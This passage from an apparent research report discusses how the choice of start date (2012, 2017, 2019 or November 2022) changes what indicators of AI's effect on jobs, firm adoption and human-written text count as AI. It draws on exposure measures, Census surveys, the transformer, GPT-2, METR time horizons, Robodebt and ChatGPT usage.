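The measure from Felten and colleagues covers ten applications of AI, including language modelling and image generation as well as predictive uses. It can therefore be used both before and after ChatGPT's release, and Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, chose it for their study of recent American employment. Gulati (2025), in *Benchmarking the Future of Work*, also covers both predictive and generative AI, by linking progress on standard tests of language, reasoning and vision to the same 52 abilities. With such measures, researchers can follow the same occupations from 2012 to the present under one definition of AI. But an average over many kinds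 of AI can hide a large advance in one of them. A translator's score, for example, depends partly on how well AI plays strategy games, so other studies measure exposure to language models on its own.

### Jobs in the 2010s

Acemoglu and colleagues conducted the most detailed American study of a period starting around 2012. They used nearly all online job advertisements in the United States from 2010 to October 2018, which Burning Glass collected from about 40,000 websites. They grouped the advertisements into more than a million establishments, each consisting of one firm in one local labour market. They left out the information sector and professional and business services because firms there mostly supply AI to others. This also excluded platforms like YouTube.

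AI does not have to reduce hiring. In their model, when AI takes over some of an establishment's tasks completely, the number of other workers changes by

change in employment = [−1 + (ε × ρ − 1) × π] × exposure

where exposure is the share of tasks that AI can now do, π is how much AI cuts the cost of those tasks, ρ is how much of a cost change the firm passes on in its prices, and ε is how strongly customers respond to prices. The −1 is the work that people lose. The rest is the extra work created when a cheaper product sells better. If AI can do 10% of the tasks at 30% lower cost, the firm passes on the saving in full and ε is 2, employment falls by 7%. If ε is 5, it rises by 2%.

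To find out which effect was larger, they gave each establishment an exposure score based on the occupations it advertised for in 2010–12, then compared its vacancies in those years with its vacancies in 2016–18. Establishments one standard deviation higher on the Felten measure, roughly the gap between finance and mining, increased their AI vacancies by about 16% more. Their other vacancies fell by about 14% relative to less exposed establishments. Controlling for Webb's software score hardly changed this, so ordinary software does not seem to explain it. When they compared establishments within the same firm, the relative decline was smaller, at about 5%.

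The result depends heavily on the measure. Webb's measure also shows a fall in non-AI vacancies, but the fall shrinks or disappears under some of the stricter comparisons. The measure from Brynjolfsson and colleagues shows no consistent fall. Acemoglu and colleagues had expected this, because that measure is forward-looking and should be worse at predicting what firms did by 2018. They also used the vacancy results to estimate a 7.2% relative decline in non-AI employment by 2018, but the standard error is 4.7 points, so the data are also compatible with no decline.

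They found no effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Felten and colleagues had found in 2019 that employers advertised for more AI skills in more exposed occupations, but that these occupations did not grow any faster or slower. In Europe the pattern was, if anything, the reverse of that in the American establishments. In *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe* (2023), Stefania Albanesi and colleagues studied 16 countries from 2011 to 2019, using the measures from Webb and from Felten and colleagues. Occupations more exposed to AI increased their share of employment on average, especially those with many young or skilled workers, while wages showed little relation to exposure.

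These findings can all be true. An exposed bank may advertise fewer jobs while new firms hire more people in the same occupations. The results also depend on whether researchers measure exposure to AI or actual adoption. Babina and colleagues (2020) found that firms that invested in AI grew faster than others. Establishments that hired more AI specialists also hired more people overall, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, who suspect that growing firms are more likely to take up AI. For human influence, the most important result is probably that jobs did not decline across whole occupations. Up to 2019, these economies needed about as much human work as before, even in the occupations where AI had advanced the most.

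### Is 2012 too early?

Almost nobody outside research and a few technology companies used deep learning in 2012, so the date marks an invention rather than a time when most people could have been losing influence to it. YouTube's engineers published a description of their deep-learning recommendation system in 2016. Advertisements for AI jobs grew slowly from 2010 and began to grow quickly only around 2015–16, and official surveys of firms did not cover AI until later in the decade.

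Starting too early also includes changes that AI didn't cause. American unemployment fell from an average of about 8% in 2012 to about 5% in 2015, as the economy recovered from the financial crisis. The recovery probably gave workers more bargaining power. An indicator measured from 2012 includes that gain, which could hide a later loss.

The case for starting in 2012 is that the baseline contains less AI. If little happened in the first few years, a researcher can see that and allow for it, whereas a later start leaves out years in which AI may already have changed things. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated each establishment's exposure to AI from its mix of occupations in 2010–12 so that the mix would predate the major advances in AI. Suppose a bank had 50 clerks among 100 staff in 2011, and AI replaced 40 of them by 2017. Clerks would then make up 10 of the remaining 60 staff. A study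 with a 2017 baseline would classify the bank as barely exposed, although AI had already cut its staff by 40%.

An early baseline also helps check whether AI caused a later change. Acemoglu and colleagues split their period in two and estimated how much non-AI vacancies changed at establishments one standard deviation more exposed to AI. The estimates below are approximate percentages from the comparison without controls, with standard errors in brackets.

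| Measure of exposure | 2010–14 | 2014–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | −1.9 (4.8) | −11.9 (3.8) |
| Webb | −7.5 (3.4) | −9.7 (2.4) |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | +3.7 (2.7) | +3.3 (2.1) |

On the Felten measure, hiring fell only once AI vacancies started rising quickly, which is consistent with AI having caused the fall. On Webb's measure, establishments more exposed to AI were already reducing hiring before 2014, when few firms were hiring people to work on AI. Some of that earlier fall disappears after controlling for industry, firm size and location, but it still suggests that part of the later decline had another cause. An economist using Webb's measure with data from 2014 onward would have found a fall of nearly 10% but could not have seen that it began earlier.

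## What does a 2017 start count as AI?

In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. A researcher who starts in 2017 counts AI built on this design and treats the deep learning of the AlexNet years as part of the baseline. For almost two years after publication, though, very few people outside research laboratories used a transformer. A more practical reason to choose 2017 is that the US government's economy-wide figures on firms' use of AI-related technologies begin that year.

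### How attention works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wanted to train translation software faster. The best systems at the time mostly used recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary of it:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is word number t and hₜ is the summary after that word. The calculation for the fiftieth word can't begin until the one for the forty-ninth has finished, so most of a graphics chip's capacity to do thousands of calculations at once goes unused. The network also has to preserve information over many steps. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network has to process every word between "bank" and "river" before it can determine which kind of bank this is.

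A transformer compares all the words with one another directly. It computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what would help to interpret the word, the key describes what the word has to offer the others, and the value holds the information itself. To interpret "bank", the network multiplies its query q by the key kⱼ of every word j. This gives each word a score, and the network turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

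sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

weight of word j = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₘ)

The sum runs over all the words, and d is the length of the lists. Suppose there are only three words, and "river" scores 3, "bank" scores 1 and "crossing" scores 0. Their weights are then about 84%, 11% and 4%. The new description of "bank" is the weighted average of the three values, so it comes mostly from the value for "river". The original transformer did this eight times in parallel in each layer, and training determined what each set of queries and keys picked out.

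These comparisons don't depend on one another, so a graphics chip can do them all at once during training. But their number grows with the square of the text's length, so 50 words need 2,500 comparisons and 500 words need 250,000. The method was still worthwhile for sentences of ordinary length. A small transformer scored higher on English-to-German translation than Google's earlier recurrent network, with about a seventh of the training computation. A larger one, trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips, beat every earlier system on that task.

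Before 2017, Google's recurrent translator already used attention to link output words to input words. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent part, which made the network faster to train. They used standard collections of 4.5 million English–German and 36 million English–French sentence pairs, which were not unusually large. Other researchers later took advantage of the faster training to train larger networks on much more text. Google's BERT, a transformer from 2018, was trained to predict hidden words in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. This required no human translations or labels, so developers could use almost any text.

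### Two years with few users

When Uszkoreit described the transformer in August 2017, Google Translate still ran on an older design and made pronoun errors that the transformer avoided. In November 2018, Microsoft released better Chinese and German translation and credited "next generation neural net architectures", without naming them (Microsoft, 2018). The clearly documented uses begin in 2019. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, adopted large transformers that April, according to Microsoft's *Bing delivers its largest improvement in search experience using Azure GPUs*. In May, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2019) reported in *Behavior Sequence Transformer for E-commerce Recommendation in Alibaba* that a transformer was choosing products for shoppers on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site.

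Cost was one reason for the delay. Bing's engineers found that even a cut-down BERT needed 77 milliseconds on twenty processor cores to handle one piece of text, so a single improvement to search would have taken tens of thousands of servers. After they rewrote the model for graphics chips, about 2,000 rented machines could run it more than a million times a second. Microsoft's translation team instead trained a large, slow transformer and then a small network to imitate its translations. Microsoft's *Neural Machine Translation Enabling Human Parity Innovations In the Cloud* (2019) announced in June that the resulting models were now the default for nine languages.

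Google began using BERT, a transformer model, in Search in October 2019, more than two years after the transformer paper. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* said BERT would help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States. For example, when someone searched whether a Brazilian traveller to the USA needs a visa, the old software overlooked the word "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. Google Translate adopted a transformer later still. In June 2020, *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020) reported that Google had replaced Translate's 2016 system with a hybrid, in which a transformer processes the original sentence and a recurrent network produces the translation.

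These early transformers took few decisions away from people. Software had ranked search results and recommended products since the 1990s, and the transformer improved a ranking that was already automated. People may have relied on the results more as they improved, but counting searches or translations would not measure that reliance.

The gap between the paper and the use of transformers lets researchers check for pre-trends in 2017 and 2018. If workers in exposed occupations were already losing ground in those years, transformers can hardly be the reason. The check works only for transformers, because firms were already adopting other kinds of machine learning.

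### What American firms reported

In June 2018 the US Census Bureau sent its first Annual Business Survey to about 850,000 firms, which had to answer by law. Some of the questions covered their use of advanced technologies during 2017. Zolas, Kroff and colleagues (2020) explain in *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* that earlier Census surveys of technology had mostly covered manufacturing and the Bureau had seldom repeated them.

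In *AI Adoption in America* (2023), McElheran, Li and colleagues counted a firm as an AI user if it used at least one of five technologies to produce goods or services: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition or automated guided vehicles. By that count, 5.8% of firms used AI in 2017. These firms employed 18.2% of workers, because most of the very largest firms were among them. Weighting by employment can change the figure a great deal. If nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth has 410, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 82% of workers are at a firm that does, though most of those workers may never work with it themselves.

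The figure from the Bureau's next survey was lower by almost half. Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Automation and the Workforce*, found that 3.2% of firms, with 12.6% of workers, used AI in 2016–18. That period includes 2017, the year the first figure covers, so the lower figure is not evidence that AI use fell. Any firm that used AI in 2017 also used it in 2016–18, so if the Bureau had asked the same firms the same question, the second figure could not have been lower unless some firms had closed in between.

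The questions were quite different. The first questionnaire never mentioned AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* that some firms probably reported voice recognition or guided vehicles that contained none. Doctors' offices had one of the highest rates of "AI" use in 2017, at 19%, and voice recognition was especially common in healthcare, which suggests that many of them just had dictation software. The Census Bureau had asked factories about automated guided vehicles as early as 1988. Only 2.9% of firms reported machine learning. In the next survey, the Bureau asked about AI by name and defined it as work on "making machines intelligent". It also drew a smaller sample, of about 300,000 firms.

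Since September 2023 the Bureau has asked about AI every two weeks in another survey, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, and it has changed the wording once.

| Period | Firms using AI | What the Census Bureau asked about |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5.8% | Any of five technologies, without mentioning AI |
| 2016–18 | 3.2% | AI, with a definition, at any time in three years |
| September 2023 | 3.7% | AI in producing goods or services, in the past two weeks |
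| February 2024 | 5.4% | The same |
| Late 2025, before the change | about 10% | The same |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% | AI in any business function, in the past two weeks |
| Reported in December 2026 | 25.0% | The same |

The 3.2% and the 3.7% are even less alike than they look, because researchers treated firms that answered "do not know" differently. In the older surveys they dropped these firms from the calculation. In the new one they kept them, which lowers the rate:

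rate with "do not know" kept = yes / (yes + no + do not know)

Bonney and colleagues calculate that dropping those firms from the February 2024 figure too raises it from 5.4% to 6.0%, nearly double the 3.2% for 2016–18. The real increase was probably larger, because the 2024 figure covers AI use within two weeks, while the earlier one covers use within three years.

The figures weighted by employment are harder to reconcile. With "do not know" answers dropped, firms that used AI employed an average of 9.4% of workers between September 2023 and February 2024, compared with 12.6% in 2016–18. Differences between the samples are the more likely explanation, since it is very unlikely that large companies abandoned AI during the years in which ChatGPT appeared. The older survey automatically included every firm with more than 500 employees, and more than two-thirds of sampled firms responded. The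 new one gives large firms no priority, and only about 16% of sampled firms respond. Also, the person who answers for a big company may work in accounting and know little about its software. Firms that didn't know whether they used AI had 49 employees on average, compared with 34 for those that said they did.

The largest jump came in November 2025, when the Bureau replaced "producing goods or services" with "any business function" and measured use immediately rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes this to firms that already used AI in areas like marketing and administration, which the old wording left out. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use between 17% and 20% over the following months. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that use had reached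 25.0% by December 2026, but warns against comparing this directly with figures from before the change.

If the new wording still yields 1.7 times as many users as the old one would, the 25.0% corresponds to roughly 15% on the old wording. That is still a large increase since 2016–18, and other evidence suggests that recent growth is real. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many did (Federal Reserve, 2026). Lichtenberg reports that use in the latest data is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

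The breaks matter little to a researcher who only needs a reference level, because most firms did not use AI in 2017 whether the true figure was 3% or 6%. They do prevent a reliable estimate of growth. Dividing 25.0% by 5.8% suggests that AI use has grown about fourfold, while dividing it by 3.2% suggests almost eightfold, and neither calculation uses comparable figures.

All these figures measure exposure to AI. The Bureau's question about why firms adopted AI comes closest to measuring human influence. Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues found that, weighted by employment, 55% of firms using AI in 2016–18 wanted to automate tasks that people had performed. Roughly 7% of American workers were therefore at firms that used AI partly to replace human work. Most firms that had adopted advanced technologies said their number of employees had not changed. Bonney and colleagues note that firms can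 also use AI without knowing it, when it is part of a product or service they buy.

### What 2017 leaves in the baseline

By 2017 phones could transcribe speech, photo apps could find pictures of dogs, and neural networks were translating text and recommending much of what people watched on YouTube. If measurement starts in 2017, all of this is part of the baseline.

Google Translate used to split sentences into words and phrases and translate them largely independently. In September 2016, Le and Schuster (2016) announced a recurrent network in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* that processed whole sentences and made at least 55% fewer errors in several major language pairs. It immediately began handling all Chinese-to-English translation in the Google Translate apps, about 18 million translations a day. Two months later, Microsoft (2016) was using neural translation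 for ten languages, including in Skype calls. *The Best of Both Worlds (2018)* also names the Chinese search company Baidu and the translation firm Systran as early adopters.

Google Translate's recurrent network of 2016 and its hybrid model of 2020 did the same job for someone translating a Chinese contract. A 2017 start counts the improvement from the hybrid but not the one from the recurrent network. Caswell and Liang consider the two gains comparable in size, so a 2017 start leaves out about half of the progress in translation over those years. It also leaves out any work that human translators had lost by 2017.

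Governments had meanwhile automated decisions that affected people much more than a translation did. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records. If the two disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people no longer checked once they had found work. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 of these automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong.

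Australia's welfare department began the scheme known as Robodebt in 2015 and automated most of it the following year. Its software took a person's annual income from the tax office and divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year:

assumed fortnightly income = annual income / 26

It then compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. Someone who was unemployed for the first half of the year, correctly reported no income, and then earned A$26,000 in the second half would seem to have hidden A$13,000, because the formula assumed they earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies themselves, about 20,000 a year. By late 2016 the department was sending as many as 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The government stopped relying on averaged income in November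 2019, shortly before a court ruled such a debt unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to repay about 470,000 debts.

Neither system learned from data. People wrote the rules, as they had for Dutch traffic fines, and in both cases the rules were bad. Whether the two cases count as part of gradual disempowerment by AI therefore depends on the definition of AI as well as the start date.

| System | In use from | Machine learning? | New since 2012? | New since 2017? |
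|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | 2013 | No | Yes | No |
| Robodebt | 2015 | No | Yes | No |
| Neural Google Translate | 2016 | Yes | Yes | No |
| BERT in Google Search | 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A researcher who counts all automation since 2012 includes all four systems. Counting only machine learning from the same date keeps the translator but excludes MiDAS and Robodebt, although people lost far more control over their own affairs to those two than to the translator. With a 2017 start, only BERT counts under either definition.

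An indicator of human influence can register such cases without a definition of AI. One example is the share of welfare debts that an official examined before the government demanded payment. In Australia, that share would have dropped sharply in 2016 and risen again after 2019. A 2012 start would capture both changes, but a 2017 start would miss the drop, so Australians would appear to have gained influence over welfare decisions.

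## What does a 2019 start count as AI?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, the first language model that the public could use to write passable text on almost any subject. A researcher who starts in 2019 counts AI that writes, and leaves older recommendation and translation systems in the baseline. The date therefore suits indicators of who writes what people read. Economists also like 2019 because it was the last year before the pandemic.

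### GPT-2

GPT-2 is a transformer with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To avoid low-quality pages, the team used only those that people had linked to on the discussion site Reddit and other users had rated well. To write, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts the next one. It picked up some ability to translate and summarise, though nobody trained it specifically to do either.

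OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It did worse on technical subjects. It also repeated itself, changed topic abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. A person had to read each sample to tell whether it was usable.

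OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts, so it withheld the full model and at first published a version with 8% as many weights. It then released larger versions in stages, which gave it time to study the risks and benefits of each, as Solaiman (2019) explains in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

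| Release in 2019 | Weights | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | none reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

In another Cornell survey, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out some of the samples, so the result reflects GPT-2 working with a human editor. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) dates the release of the full model to 5 November. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and it was more willing to publish the full model because its output was only slightly more credible than the August version's.

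There was not much ordinary use either. From May anyone could try the smaller versions of GPT-2 on a website called TalktoTransformer.com, and in July a company released a tool based on it that completed programmers' code. Like the transformer's publication date, 2019 marks an invention that few people used at first, so it hardly matters whether a researcher starts in February or November. Compared with a November 2022 start, a 2019 start takes the next three years out of the baseline, including the releases of GPT-3 in 2020 and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in 2021.

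### A capability series that begins in 2019

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a series that reaches back to GPT-2. It measures the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete. METR first times skilled people on each task, then has the model attempt it several times, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the task length at which its chance of success is exactly one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people do.

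GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, according to a review on emptysqua.re of METR's original paper. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest reading, from 20 November 2026: up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. That is almost 50,000 times as long, though the tasks have changed and most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

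The start date affects this series too. METR (2026) found that horizons doubled about every 196 days when it used all models since 2019, which is 3.6-fold growth in a year. When it started in 2023, it found that they doubled about every 131 days, which is almost sevenfold growth in a year. Kinniment and colleagues now find a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year.

None of this measures human influence. A model with a 27-hour horizon takes no decisions away from anyone until somebody uses it, whereas Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme, took decisions about hundreds of thousands of debts away from officials using only a division by 26. METR also warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and knowledge of what happened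 before.

The tasks closest to real decision-making are the hardest to score. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR asked models to design evaluations for use in its own research, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough. The best model's work was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. If METR's staff start using such designs, AI will have gained some say over what researchers test. A record of whose designs they use would show this more directly than the time horizon does.

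### Was text from before 2019 purely human?

An indicator of who writes what people read is harder to interpret because programs were already writing some of it before GPT-2 appeared. They had long filled templates with census figures for Wikipedia, and free machine translation has been online since 1997.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a collection of 365 million English web pages. Google researchers had made it by filtering a crawl of the web from April 2019, when only the smallest version of GPT-2 was public. Dodge and colleagues looked up when the Internet Archive had first recorded each page in a random sample, and estimated that 92% dated from 2011–2019.

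Google's patent search, which machine-translates foreign patents into English, contributed more text to C4 than any other website. Dodge and colleagues therefore counted C4's patents by issuing office. Of about 90,700 patents, some 9,600, or just over 10%, came from offices that require a language other than English, such as Japan's and China's. Some of these offices also accept translations from the applicant, so software may not have translated all of these patents. But the count leaves out the European and world patent offices, which take applications in several languages. One of the machine-translated examples that Dodge and colleagues link to is a German application to the world office.

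The 9,600 patents show that the crawl contained machine-made text, but they are only about one page in 38,000. Dodge and colleagues looked for such text on this one site and did not estimate its share of the whole collection. C4's filters were meant to remove anything that wasn't natural English, so they had probably removed some of the clumsiest machine text.

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked at far more of the web. They started with sentence pairs from 32 web crawls, dated December 2017 to February 2020, that software had matched across languages by meaning. They merged the pairs into groups, so that "hello", "hola" and "olá" became one group of three. This gave them 6.4 billion different sentences in 90 languages. They then used another program to score translation quality in eight language directions, with a million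 sentence pairs for each.

| Languages in which a sentence appears | Share of translated sentences | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 |

The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse the translations were. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines produced most of the translations of sentences that appeared in many languages. They searched the web for 100 of these sentences and found that most came from shallow articles on subjects like deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. They suspect that publishers produced such articles in English and had software translate them into many languages to earn money from advertising.

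The last three rows add up to 57.1%, which is the share of *translated* sentences that exist in three or more languages, not the machine-translated share of the web. Only 9.4% of all English sentences had any translation, and many of those were presumably the originals. For French the figure was 17.5%. Languages with little text online had much higher proportions, and Thompson and colleagues infer that machine translation made up a large fraction of everything on the web in those languages. They give no exact percentage because their evidence is indirect. The crawler follows links between versions of the same page and the matching software favours machine translations, which probably both inflate the results. But the software also misses more matches in small languages.

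GPT-2 can't explain these findings, because the full model was public for only the last few months of the period. An earlier start date wouldn't give a purely human baseline either, because free machine translation is older than all four milestones. Thompson and colleagues knew of no more recent public collection that would allow the same analysis, so their figures are for the web around 2019 and don't show how it has changed since.

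Whether machine translation belongs in the indicator depends on what the researcher wants to know. In a translated Japanese patent, an engineer decided what the patent claims and software chose only the English words, so a person still created most of the content. There is a stronger case for counting the boat-owner articles as machine-made, since probably nobody checked the translations before publishing them. Suppose machines produced 20% of what people read in a small language in 2019 and produce 50% today. The human share has fallen by 30 points, but a researcher who assumed that people wrote everything in 2019 would report a fall of 50 points.

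For English the error is probably much smaller, since crawls count pages whether or not anyone reads them, and few people read translated patents. Dodge and colleagues note that the sites with the most text in C4 overlap little with the sites people visit most.

### The last year before the pandemic

American unemployment averaged 3.7% in 2019, reached almost 15% in April 2020 and had fallen to 3.4% by January 2023. A labour indicator that started in 2020 would begin in a slump, and the recovery would look like a gain in workers' influence. Starting in 2019 avoids this, which is why economists often compare today's economy with the one before the pandemic.

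Any change measured from 2019 also includes the effects of the pandemic. Americans did about 28% of their paid working days from home by mid-2023, four times the 2019 rate, according to *The Evolution of Work from Home* (2023) by Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis. Remote work may have changed workers' bargaining power in either direction, since they could apply to distant employers but also had to compete with distant applicants. Lockdowns also affected politics, as governments closed schools and shops by decree, and culture, as people stuck at home spent more time on platforms that recommend what to watch. An indicator of human influence could have fallen in 2020 for these reasons even if AI had not changed.

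Technology companies, whose programmers are among the workers most exposed to language models, grew quickly during the pandemic and then cut jobs. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 and 87,000 in September 2022. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it announced 11,000 job cuts. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he had wrongly expected the pandemic's surge in online business to last. Interest rates had also risen from near zero to about 4% that year, which made expansion more expensive.

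Comparing occupations more exposed to AI with those less exposed does not solve the problem, because the pandemic affected the two groups differently. Office staff could mostly work from home, while many waiters and hotel cleaners lost their jobs. Many office jobs are also exposed to language models, so an effect of the pandemic can easily look like an effect of AI.

Imagine a company with 100 programmers in 2019, 140 in November 2022 and 110 in 2026. In 2026 it has 10% more programmers than in 2019, but 21% fewer than in November 2022. Starting in November 2022 counts the end of the hiring boom as a loss, while starting in 2019 hides any jobs that AI has removed since the boom, because the boom added so many. To find AI's effect, a researcher would need to know how many programmers the company would have employed in 2026 without AI.

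2019 is a poor treatment date for an event study, because hardly anyone used GPT-2 and the lockdowns began only 13 months after OpenAI announced it. Despite the pandemic, 2019 is worth keeping as a reference level for jobs, mainly as a check on November 2022, when technology hiring was only just coming down from its peak. But workers were in an unusually strong position in 2019. Unemployment fell to 3.5% that September, the lowest for almost 50 years. An average of 2017 to 2019 would depend less on one good year. It also helps to report the loss up to November 2022 separately from the loss since. The earlier period includes the lockdowns and the hiring boom but very little use of language models. The later period includes most of that use but also the end of the boom, so for programmers the split only partly separates the effects of AI from those of the pandemic.

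A 2019 start works better for written text. The pandemic changed how much people read online, but it gave publishers no new way to produce articles without writers. A 2019 baseline therefore causes few problems when measuring the human share of what people read, provided that the researcher counts the machine translations that already existed in 2019.

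## What does a November 2022 start count as AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A researcher who starts there counts mass personal use of large language models as AI, and treats everything from AlexNet to the first GPT-3 products as part of the baseline. It is the only one of the four start dates on which the public could use the new system immediately. Most research on AI-written text uses this date as the cutoff, and data on people's conversations with AI exist only for the years after it.

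### From one million users to 1.2 billion

ChatGPT was built on existing technology. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. But GPT-3 mostly continued whatever text it received, and people used it through developers' tools or other companies' products. For ChatGPT, OpenAI used human ratings to train a newer model to answer questions and follow instructions, and offered it free in a chat window.

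Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, describe ChatGPT's launch as a jump in public awareness and use. The models' capabilities had been improving continuously, and the researchers conclude that no single release date cleanly separates the time before AI from the time after.

Use grew as shown below. The December 2026 figure is from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, and the rest are from 문 (2026), *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*.

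| Date | ChatGPT users |
|---|---|
| Five days after release | 1 million sign-ups |
| About a year after release | 100 million a week |
| August 2024 | 200 million a week |
| October 2025 | 800 million a week |
| February 2026 | 900 million a week |
| July 2026 | 1 billion active users |
| December 2026 | more than 1.2 billion a week |

OpenAI reached a billion active users later than it had planned, partly because of competition, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The figures leave out people who use only a rival chatbot. They are also a poor measure of influence, since someone who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as someone who has ChatGPT write all their letters.

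A year after ChatGPT's release, roughly one person in 80 worldwide used it each week, and about one in seven does now. The number of users quadrupled between August 2024 and October 2025. November 2022 works better as a baseline than as a treatment date, because data from that month include no use of ChatGPT, but most of today's users began at least two years later.

### An exposure measure built around ChatGPT

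In March 2023 Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, published a measure of how exposed American occupations are to large language models. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They took 19,265 tasks from O*NET, the same US database of occupations that earlier exposure measures used, and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task without making the result worse. Each task got one of three labels:

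- E1 if ChatGPT or the OpenAI Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, would be enough.
- E2 if it would take additional software built on a language model. Image generators count here too.
- E0 if neither would halve the time, or if quality would suffer.

An occupation's beta score is the weighted average

β = Σ (w × s) / Σ w

where s is 1 for an E1 task, 0.5 for an E2 task and 0 for an E0 task. The weight w is 2 for tasks that O*NET calls core and 1 for those it calls supplemental. E2 tasks count half because someone first has to invest in the extra software.

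The example below is an online merchant with only four tasks. The e-mail task comes from O*NET, and the other three tasks and all the labels are invented.

| Task | Weight w | Label | w × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write product descriptions | 2 | E1 | 2 |
| Use sales records to decide what to reorder | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Pack parcels | 2 | E0 | 0 |
| Confirm completed transactions by e-mail | 1 | E1 | 1 |

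The weights add up to 7 and the last column to 4, so β is 4/7, or 0.57. Eloundou and colleagues also calculate α, which ignores E2 tasks, and ζ, which counts them in full. For this merchant, α is 0.43 and ζ is 0.71. Like the older exposure scores, these scores don't show whether AI would help the merchant or take over the work.

Online shops had software that sent confirmations automatically long before 2022, so a language model would save the merchant nothing on the e-mail task. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that their raters struggled with tasks that existing technology could automate, such as making reservations. If such a task is rated E1, the measure counts old automation as an effect of language models.

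By the beta measure, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. These figures depend heavily on the weight given to E2 tasks, which are exposed only with additional software. According to the human raters, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the language model alone, but up to 49% did when additional software was included. Much of this software did not exist in early 2023. AI agents now do some of these tasks, so applying the original scores to 2026 means relying on a judgement of AI's abilities made more than three years earlier.

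The labels are also fairly rough. The human raters knew language models well but mostly did not work in the occupations they rated. Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the tasks, and it agreed with the humans about two-thirds of the time, and more closely on whole occupations. Some results look odd, such as a fairly high score for barbers, which the researchers attributed to not weighting tasks by importance.

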